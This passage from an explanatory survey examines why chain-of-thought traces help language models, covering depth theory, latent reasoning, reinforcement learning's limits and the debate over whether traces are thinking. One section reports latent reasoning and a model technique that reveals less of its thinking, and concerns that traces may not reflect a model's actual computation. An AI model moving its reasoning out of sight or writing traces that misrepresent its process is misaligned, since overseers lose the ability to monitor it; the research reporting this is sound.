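The left-hand part of the formula, which describes what transformers can do, assumes an idealized transformer. Each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching earlier tokens and ignores all others, whereas real attention gives every token at least a little weight. A token cannot attend to itself. Each layer can also select part of its input before normalizing it, which slightly generalizes the usual design. The right-hand part, the upper limit, does not depend on these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of tokens can be far too many in practice, since each one requires a pass through a large network.

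### Why meaningless tokens don't have the same effect

Each token brings its own run through the layers, so a row of dots after the question adds computation, but of a different kind from a chain of thought. Suppose a developer appends 1,000 dots to the list of swaps. Each dot's position in the network can hold a partial result, such as the combined effect of swaps 5 and 6. But because the developer has already fixed what the next token will be, no result from the last layer can return to the first. The network processes all the dots at once, and its longest chain of dependent operations is still only as long as its stack of layers.

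Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that an idealized transformer of fixed depth, given polynomially many padding tokens, can solve every problem in TC⁰ and no others. The padding lets it check many possibilities in parallel. If a statement concerns *k* positions in an input of length *n*, then *n*ᵏ padding tokens are enough to give each combination of positions its own token.

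Padding can still help a good deal within that limit. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed precision can solve some problems only with padding. They also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which the transformers learned with padding but appeared unable to learn without it. Padding is still strictly weaker than a chain of thought, and it has had mixed results in trained language models.

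These limits hold under more than one idealization. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) varied the attention type, width and precision in their model of a padded transformer. They identified precision and depth as the main factors in what it can compute.

A network can also gain depth without writing anything, by running the same block of layers several times in one pass. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as expanding the workspace and recurrence as adding sequential depth. If the number of repetitions grows with log *n*, a padded transformer can solve the five-cup problem at any length. These theorems therefore require a long enough chain of dependent operations, and writing text is only one way to get it.

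### Joining facts that rarely appear together

Some questions need few steps and still seem to benefit from a chain of thought. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Answering it takes only two lookups, so depth is hardly the problem. But an encyclopedia's page on France names the capital without describing its weather, which is on the page about Paris. Training on such pages gives a model few examples that link "France's capital" directly to "oceanic climate". If the model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", each of the two steps is common in its training data.

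The argument is about probabilities. Suppose a model needs the probability of *C* given *A* but has rarely seen the two together, and *A* affects *C* only through *B*. It can then go through *B*:

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) · P(*B* | *A*), summed over the values of *B*

Say *B* is true 90% of the time when *A* is true, and *C* is true 80% of the time when *B* is true and 20% of the time when *B* is false. Then, when *A* is true, *C* has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A model that answers directly might instead give the overall probability of *C*, which could be 0.5.

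Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables linked in a chain, where the training data shows only neighboring pairs. Their ideal learner minimizes its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls it toward treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appear together in the data, only the penalty affects its direct estimate, so it gives every value the same probability. An estimate that goes through the variables in between is always closer to the truth on average.

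They then tested the idea on a 10-layer transformer trained from scratch on data from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. They kept certain pairs of variables from ever appearing in the same training example. When each example showed a small neighborhood of connected variables, the model estimated the relationships between held-out pairs much better if it first generated values for other variables. It did about as well when it chose those variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Generating irrelevant variables did not help, which is evidence that the content of the intermediate steps mattered here, not just their number.

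Intermediate steps did not help substantially when the training examples showed nearly all variables at once, or when they grouped variables that had little to do with each other. The model's direct estimates were almost perfect for connected variables it had seen together. A model could also learn to estimate directly from complete examples that included the relevant pairs, but it needed more than three times as much training to match the accuracy of step-by-step estimates from local data.

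If the depth argument is right, a chain of thought should help most on problems with many dependent steps, even familiar ones. If the locality argument is right, a chain of thought should help with unfamiliar combinations of familiar facts, even when there are only two facts, and a deeper network would not remove the need for it. Both arguments can be true of the same model. However, the artificial variables are very different from language, and Prystawski and colleagues say their findings apply mainly to models that get no worked examples in the prompt.

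Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, study prompts that contain worked examples. They object that the depth explanation neglects the model's uncertainty about which task to perform. In their analysis, worked examples help by showing the model how to break a problem into smaller tasks that it mastered during pretraining. This account fits the 2022 prompting experiments well but explains less about current reasoning models, which usually break problems down without examples in the prompt. It also does not refute the theorems, because a model with no uncertainty about the task can still have too few layers to perform it.

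### From possible networks to trained ones

To prove that a transformer with a chain of thought can solve some problem, theorists choose the weights by hand. Such a proof doesn't guarantee that training would find those weights, or that a model trained on ordinary text would write the right kind of steps. The small networks that learned the swap and arithmetic tasks had correct worked solutions to imitate, while R1-Zero had to find useful steps by trial and error.

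Whether training finds a solution can depend on details that the theory leaves out. The odd-or-even problem from London and Kanade's experiment is in TC⁰, so a fixed number of layers should be enough. Yet their two-layer networks seemed unable to learn it without padding. Li and colleagues used a different training setup and reported that a single layer was enough.

The impossibility theorems are stronger in this respect because they cover every possible setting of the weights. But they only establish that a network of fixed depth will get at least one problem of some length wrong, and they don't give that length for any actual model. If a network could combine neighboring swaps perfectly and had enough layers for ten rounds, it could handle about a thousand swaps in one pass. The pencil problem has only three operations, so its difficulty for earlier models can't have come from a hard limit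 on depth. More likely, those models had not learned to chain the operations internally but had seen many sums worked line by line in training.

The constructions also never make mistakes, whereas real models do. If a model writes each row of the cup problem correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error, it completes 1,000 swaps without an error only about 37% of the time. A model can therefore fail even when its trace is long enough in theory, and reasoning models do fail on some long problems whose steps they can carry out individually.

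The depth argument shows that a trace can perform part of the computation, and that it must do so for long chains of dependent steps unless the network gains depth in some other way. To do this, the tokens must carry the intermediate results that later steps need. The theorems don't require these tokens to be readable or to describe everything else that happens inside the network.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

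At the end of a forward pass, the network computes the probabilities for the next token from a list of thousands of numbers called a hidden state. The software then picks one token, and only that token is added to the text. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one token can carry at most 17 bits of information. Some researchers have therefore tried feeding the hidden state itself back into the first layer, which they call latent reasoning.

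*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes the basic procedure. After a marker that opens the thought, the model runs for a set number of steps without choosing any tokens. At each step, its final hidden state, sometimes slightly transformed, becomes the next input. After a closing marker, the model writes its answer in words. Because the result of each step returns to the first layer, this procedure adds depth just as a written chain does.

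The best-known early system is Coconut, from 2024. According to *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), Coconut's developers argued that a vector can keep several lines of reasoning open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes other designs, some of which refine a set of vectors together, while others keep the extra computation inside the network's layers with no separate thought.

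By late 2026, published work on latent reasoning was still small in scale. Existing methods typically use around 10 latent steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), whereas written traces often run to thousands of tokens. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) tested their method on models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of R1's size. The method raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, for every *k* they tried, and reduced the computation needed for each reasoning step.

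A better score doesn't prove that the vectors contain reasoning. *CALR* (2026) tested a system that learned its vectors from images of written reasoning. The system relied on having vectors present, but swapping in vectors from a different problem barely changed its accuracy. Attempts to decode the vectors also recovered little about the specific problem. The paper's explanation is that the model can see the question while it answers, so training never forces it to use the reasoning the vectors are supposed to carry. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* cites similar findings from language, chess and visual tasks, and notes that learned vectors can improve a model's answers even when the same set is used for every question. In such cases the vectors may work more like a good prompt than a calculation.

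Written steps have an advantage in training because ordinary text contains many worked examples but no examples of reasoning in hidden states. Many latent reasoning methods therefore draw on written reasoning. Some train a student model to match a teacher that writes out its steps. *INTACT* (2026) converts only the first few steps into vectors and has the model write the rest.

Developers of the leading commercial models may have taken a more limited step. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said the technique was "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI's chief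 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that the model uses recurrence.

If the report is right, Astra does more computation per token but still writes a trace, unlike a model that reasons entirely in vectors. A doubled depth is still a fixed depth, so the impossibility theorems would still apply. But the practical effect could be large. In the idealized cup problem, a network with ten rounds can handle about a thousand swaps without writing anything down, and one with twenty rounds can handle about a million.

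## The view that reasoning training brings out existing ability

The depth argument explains why writing out steps can help a model, but not where the model learned which steps to write. One influential view is that a base model, which has only been pretrained on text, already has the useful skills, and that reinforcement learning mainly makes it use them more often. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the strongest version of this view, that no later training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining.

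The training procedure gives some reason to expect this, since it can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. But each update also changes which responses the model produces next. Go programs trained with similar feedback have gone from random moves to superhuman play, so the procedure alone doesn't rule out new abilities.

### Measuring the range of problems a model can solve

A model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to solve it, or may solve it only occasionally. To tell these cases apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

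Drawing exactly *k* answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. The standard estimator uses a larger sample:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of answers sampled for a problem, *c* is the number of those that are correct, *k* is the number of attempts allowed (at most *n*), and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. C(*n*, *k*) counts the possible sets of *k* answers from the sample, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) counts the sets that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and *k* is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.53. Evaluators average pass@*k* over all problems in a test.

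Suppose a test has two problems. On each attempt, a base model has a 0.10 chance of solving the first and a 0.02 chance of solving the second. After training, the chances are 0.70 and 0. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base, first problem | Base, second problem | Base, average | Trained, average |
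|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 14 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. Training made the model reliable on the first problem and removed the approach that occasionally worked on the second.

### The crossing in real models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they mainly compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They also tested programming and problems with images. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models led at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds.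 On Minerva, a mathematics and science test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved.

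Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed its results on held-out competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement in single attempts came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. The later decline in pass@256 may have to do with the small training set. It had only 2,000 problems, and at 128 per step, the model went through each about 29 times. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, whose models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% at *k* = 256, close to the base model's 69.1%. These runs suggest that training leaves the range of solvable problems about the same, rather than shrinking it much.

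Yue and colleagues suggest that language differs from Go because it has far more possible moves. A response very unlike what the base model would write is nearly always nonsense and earns no reward, so reinforcement learning stays close to familiar solutions. Distillation doesn't have this limit, because the examples come from another model. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 outscored its base model at every *k* they tested. This result contradicts the strongest version of the view, which covers all later training, but fits a narrower version that covers only reinforcement learning.

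More recent work has found similar limits. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 was 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

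Part of the improvement in single attempts may come from finishing in time rather than reasoning better, since every test has a token limit (*What Outcome RL Buys*, 2026). The paper counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at the problem and got every one wrong. This criterion can overcount new knowledge, since a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 85% of the time. Even so, the paper attributes the gains mostly to finishing and reliability, and only rarely to solving problems the base model couldn't.

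### Lucky guesses

A large *k* gives a model many chances to be right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts per problem (*k*) up to 1,024. Another AI model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand on some of the traces. With so many attempts per problem, even occasional errors by the judge could affect the result.

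They also offer a mathematical argument that rewarding answers favors sound reasoning. Let *p* be the share of traces with correct reasoning, *α* the chance that such a trace ends in the right answer, and *β* the chance that a flawed trace does. With a large group of attempts, the average advantage of a correct trace is

(1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever *α* is greater than *β*, so training makes sound traces more likely on average, although the reward doesn't depend on them. The argument is compatible with the view it is meant to answer, however. If *p* is zero, there are no sound traces to reinforce.

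Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the traces behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct trace. For AIME, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without any working. The base model solved seven very hard problems among the rest, and five of the six they could clearly judge had a correct trace. Base models also caught up in programming, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Lucky guesses probably inflate some mathematics scores at large *k*, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

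### Getting a trained model's results from a base model

If a base model already has the skills, researchers should be able to elicit them without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by changing how the software picks responses. A base model assigns a probability to every possible response, and their method, power sampling, raises that probability to the fourth power. If one solution was twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely.

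Computing this exactly would require going through every possible response, so the method approximates it by repeated revision. The software generates a block of text, picks a random earlier position, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version depending on how probable each version is. It repeats this revision step ten times per block and generates about nine times as many tokens as normal sampling.

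On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, power sampling raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, power sampling did slightly better than reinforcement learning, 57.3% against 53.7%. But making each token choice less random was enough to reach 69.0% on MATH-500, so most of the improvement there didn't require power sampling.

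Power sampling helped much less in the 2026 tests by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, where the base model already chose tokens less randomly. It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. It brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. So making a base model's most likely solutions even more likely does not fully replace training.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) set only the first two tokens of the response: a period with two line breaks, then "Okay". This raised the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, from 42% to 78% on MATH-500. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%, and that training had also made the same opening much more common.

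Because Olmo's training data is public, Wang and colleagues could find out why the opening works. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces that the developers included in a late stage of pretraining. When the researchers repeated that stage on a smaller scale with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout, "Chicken" became an effective opening too, and accuracy with it rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. A modern base model's existing ability may therefore come partly from reasoning traces that its developers included in pretraining, so its success with a two-token cue doesn't show that ordinary text alone can teach a model to reason this way.

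Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate reasoning skills from the decision to use them. They sorted the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes it toward that behavior. The base model then wrote the response. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different token, a classifier based on the trained model's activity selected a type of behavior, and the software pushed the base model in the corresponding direction.

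For four models trained by reinforcement learning, these hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and trained model on average, with pushes on only 5% to 12% of tokens. In the two models where Venhoff and colleagues tested choosing the behavior at random, the hybrids closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. For four distilled models, the hybrids closed only about 11%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviors it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones.

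The result is weaker on harder problems. The hybrid for the largest model trained by reinforcement learning closed 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only 60% on MATH-500. The hybrids also need the trained model running alongside them, and the researchers fitted the directions to that model's token choices. The low recovery for distilled models could mean the researchers failed to find the right directions.

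Knowing when to use an ability can itself be difficult. Zhang, Lu and colleagues let their 4-billion-parameter base model write AIME solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. That is still about 250 substitutions in a typical response of 6,200 tokens. One fixed rule, forcing "Wait" at set points, lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, although the trained model uses the word often.

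### Many short attempts instead of one long trace

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, asked whether a trained reasoning model still needs its long trace. They took a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and filled its thinking block with the single statement that it had finished thinking. The model then went straight to its solution, which it still wrote out step by step rather than giving only the final answer. They call this method NoThinking.

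With one attempt and no token limit, NoThinking did worse than full thinking on most tests. The difference shrank as the number of attempts, *k*, grew, and at the largest *k* NoThinking matched full thinking on every test while using between a fifth and a half of the tokens per attempt. NoThinking did better when tokens were limited. With about 700 tokens per response, it scored 51.3% on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, against 28.9% for thinking that the software cut short.

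This is evidence that separate attempts can replace much of the searching in a long trace. It doesn't suggest that training added nothing, because even without thinking, the distilled model did much better than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size on AIME and programming.

Parallel sampling means generating several responses at once and then choosing among them. It saves time because no response has to wait for another. For formal mathematical proofs, a program can check each attempt, so a single success is enough. On these proofs, NoThinking with parallel sampling matched full thinking while taking a seventh of the time and using a quarter of the tokens.

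Most questions don't come with a checker, so a common substitute is majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer. On the 2025 AIME, with 3,500 tokens per response, at least one NoThinking attempt was correct on 53.7% of the problems, but majority voting got only 33.3% right. In the two-problem example, majority voting with the trained model would almost always be correct on the first problem. The base model is right on that problem only 10% of the time, so majority voting fails whenever some wrong answer is more common.

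The trained model's lead at *k* = 1 therefore matters most to someone who wants one answer. Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. If a task requires ten correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds in about 60% of them. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore enable a model to complete, more often than not, a long task that it would otherwise almost always fail.

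### Longer training and combined skills

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier studies had trained on a single subject, such as mathematics, and ended before the models had really begun to explore. Liu and colleagues reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also some loss in pass@k. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* likewise found a real but modest reasoning gain from sustained training, smaller than the gain from better formatting. More steps alone are not enough, since pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' longest run.

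Reinforcement learning might also create new abilities by combining old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. The models were then tested on chains of three problems, which they had not seen in training. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and they found solutions with structures they had not practiced.

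Training on each skill separately works less well. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after training but struggled with problems that combined them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same for operations on data structures, where models had to train on combined tasks to learn how the parts interact. These experiments mostly report accuracy over a few attempts, so a base model might still have found some of the combined solutions in hundreds of attempts.

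### Experiments that control what the base model knows

Nobody knows everything in the pretraining data of a large commercial model, so it is hard to say what reinforcement learning added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted only if every step was correct, which excluded lucky guesses.

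On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard. Reinforcement learning also carried the skill over to a particular context, such as a school, when problems set in that context made up 1% of the pretraining data, even though those examples were of the simplest kind, but not when they made up 0.1% or were absent.

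Other controlled studies support both parts of this result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human chess games and then on puzzles, and could estimate their performance after reinforcement learning from how well they had learned to predict the games. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the models had first been fine-tuned on worked examples, reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely. Pass@32 is a fairly weak test of new ability, though, because base models sometimes need hundreds of attempts to catch up.

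*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes a more specific condition, based on experiments in an artificial world where a model had to learn to switch actions after its own failures. The result depended on how many groups of attempts could be expected to include a success with the new action. If that number was above a threshold, the model learned the new action and applied it across different rules; otherwise, training reinforced the old habit.

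The scale of training therefore affects which rare skills a model can learn from it. If a base model uses a successful method once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of including it. A run of 100 groups would produce one or two successes, while R1-Zero's training, which used more than 300,000 groups, would produce about 5,000. Most experiments that found a fixed ceiling used much shorter runs and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may underestimate what the largest training runs can add.

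## Two views on whether the text is thinking

A reasoning trace can carry intermediate results from one forward pass to the next, and reinforcement learning makes useful kinds of trace more common. Neither fact settles whether producing the text is thinking. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agree that the models work but disagree about why. Bubeck holds that OpenAI's models reason as people do, while Kambhampati holds that the words in a trace may have little to do with how a model finds its answer.

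### Bubeck's case and the unit distance result

In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a Quanta Magazine journalist asked Bubeck whether an OpenAI model had used anything besides its own chain of thought to disprove a famous conjecture, such as Lean, a program that checks proofs. Bubeck replied that the whole point was that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason.

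Bubeck also measures progress by "AGI time", which The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* describes as the length of a student's thinking that a model can simulate. Bubeck estimates that it rose from minutes to days or even a week in two years. But AGI time compares amounts of work, and a model could match a week of a student's work by a very different method.

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With unit spacing, nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid gives about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs, where *C* is a constant. The second term of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement.

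In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The number of pairs per point therefore grows by about 1% each time the number of points doubles, whereas on Erdős's grid that percentage shrinks towards zero.

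Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Sawin found that a natural generalisation, using more and more points from one richer number system, only leads back to Erdős's result. The model instead kept the bound on the size of the numbers fixed and used a sequence of ever richer number systems, projecting their points onto the plane.

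Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The paper reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search through proof strategies. The proof therefore doesn't fit the explanation, from Kambhampati and others, that current AI systems succeed partly because ordinary software guides a model and checks its output.

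The argument from results is that anyone would call the same work reasoning if a person had done it. A graduate student who had found the counterexample would now be a celebrity, according to the Mathematical Association of America column *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

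### What the released trace can tell

Bubeck told Quanta that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. But OpenAI published a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with Codex. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model's working ran to hundreds of pages, and the outside experts saw only an edited version.

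The summary reads like a mathematician's notes. One passage describes the enormous complexity of certain algebraic constructions, suggests that this might be "a source of possible counterexamples", and concludes that number fields deserve a closer look. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that most of the text tries to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model ran through many ideas quickly, then worked out the decisive one methodically. Shankar calls the result a very "human" proof, and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI told Scientific American that the output resembled Sawhney's own way of working.

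In its proof, the model built its number systems from structures called 3-towers, although 2-towers would have been slightly simpler. The mathematicians could not tell why, but they found a line in the summary about possible "nuisances" with 2-towers. This is weak evidence that the model acted on the reason it wrote down, because the people who rewrote the text already knew the finished proof, and the model could have written down a reason that did not cause its choice.

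The companion paper also describes ways the model worked differently from a mathematician. Thomas Bloom credits it with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using increasingly complex number systems, but such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that one success doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

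Gowers proposed a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert receives hints that take *k* bits to write down and then needs time *t* to reconstruct the proof. The difficulty is roughly the smallest possible value of 2ᵏ + *t*, since an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ combinations. For the unit distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain other quantities bounded. Gowers guesses that even a complete list of hints would be fairly short, so a patient search through known techniques might find the proof.

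Gowers saw no obvious sign in the released text that the model searches much less efficiently than people do. But he also raised the possibility that much more "actual thought" goes on behind each step the model presents. If so, the model may well be reasoning, but readers of the text see only part of its reasoning.

### Reasoning without the comparison to people

A more modest argument doesn't depend on resemblance to humans. Quanta describes the basic procedure of reasoning as linking logical steps to reach a sound conclusion. This definition doesn't mention brains or experience, so any system that meets it is reasoning. OpenAI uses a similar idea in treating mathematics as a test of reasoning, because a long proof works only if it holds together from beginning to end.

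Even within OpenAI, not everyone agrees with Bubeck's comparison with people. According to The Decoder, Jakub Pachocki, who leads the company's research, believes that reasoning models can generate new knowledge even though their reasoning differs from human thinking.

The functional argument is the stronger of the two, in part because it requires less to be true. But it applies more easily to a finished proof than to the process that produced it. Experts can check that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, but the model could have found those lines in some other way. In the 1990s a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by brute-force search, and its moves were good regardless of how it found them. Extending the argument to reasoning traces requires showing that the written steps led the model to its conclusion, and Kambhampati doubts that they did.

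### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, described what language models are good at as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so its output can resemble thousands of training texts without matching any of them. To test whether a model is planning or retrieving, Kambhampati proposed making retrieval less effective. Renaming the objects and actions in a planning problem, for example, makes the wording unfamiliar without changing the logic.

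Kambhampati has since extended this account to reasoning models, which he places "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares a trace to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. On this view, writing "14 boxes of 12 pencils make 168 pencils" in the pencil problem would make the text resemble the many worked solutions in the training data, where a line such as "168 − 96 = 72" is likely to come next, but it would not record a thought. Training on checked answers would teach the model to combine such lines more reliably, without necessarily teaching it a general method.

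This is a working hypothesis, which Kambhampati doesn't consider settled. It is also hard to say where retrieval ends. A model that retrieves a general step, such as subtracting what someone has given away, and applies it correctly to new numbers does much of what people do to solve such a problem. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Kambhampati has said that in general nobody can tell whether a system solved a problem by reasoning or from memory. If he is right, correct answers alone can't establish either retrieval or reasoning.

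He also told Quanta that a model is unlikely to describe its reasoning step by step before it answers, because this is much harder than guessing the answer. This is a good reason to doubt that a trace reports reasoning done elsewhere in the network, but a weaker reason to doubt that the trace is the reasoning itself. The small networks that Li and colleagues trained to rearrange five objects had no separate reasoning to describe, and writing the next arrangement was easier for them than answering directly.

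### The case against the word "thought"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues set out the full argument in *Position* (2025) and presented a revised version in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They object to describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They consider the description wishful, with little concrete evidence to support it, and say it gives users false confidence and may lead researchers in fruitless directions. Their main question is whether a trace leads to the solution in any logical way, beyond changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. They put less weight on whether the trace resembles human thinking, which they consider hard to define.

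They offer a tentative alternative, in which the model learns to extend its own prompt:

P(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > P(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*))

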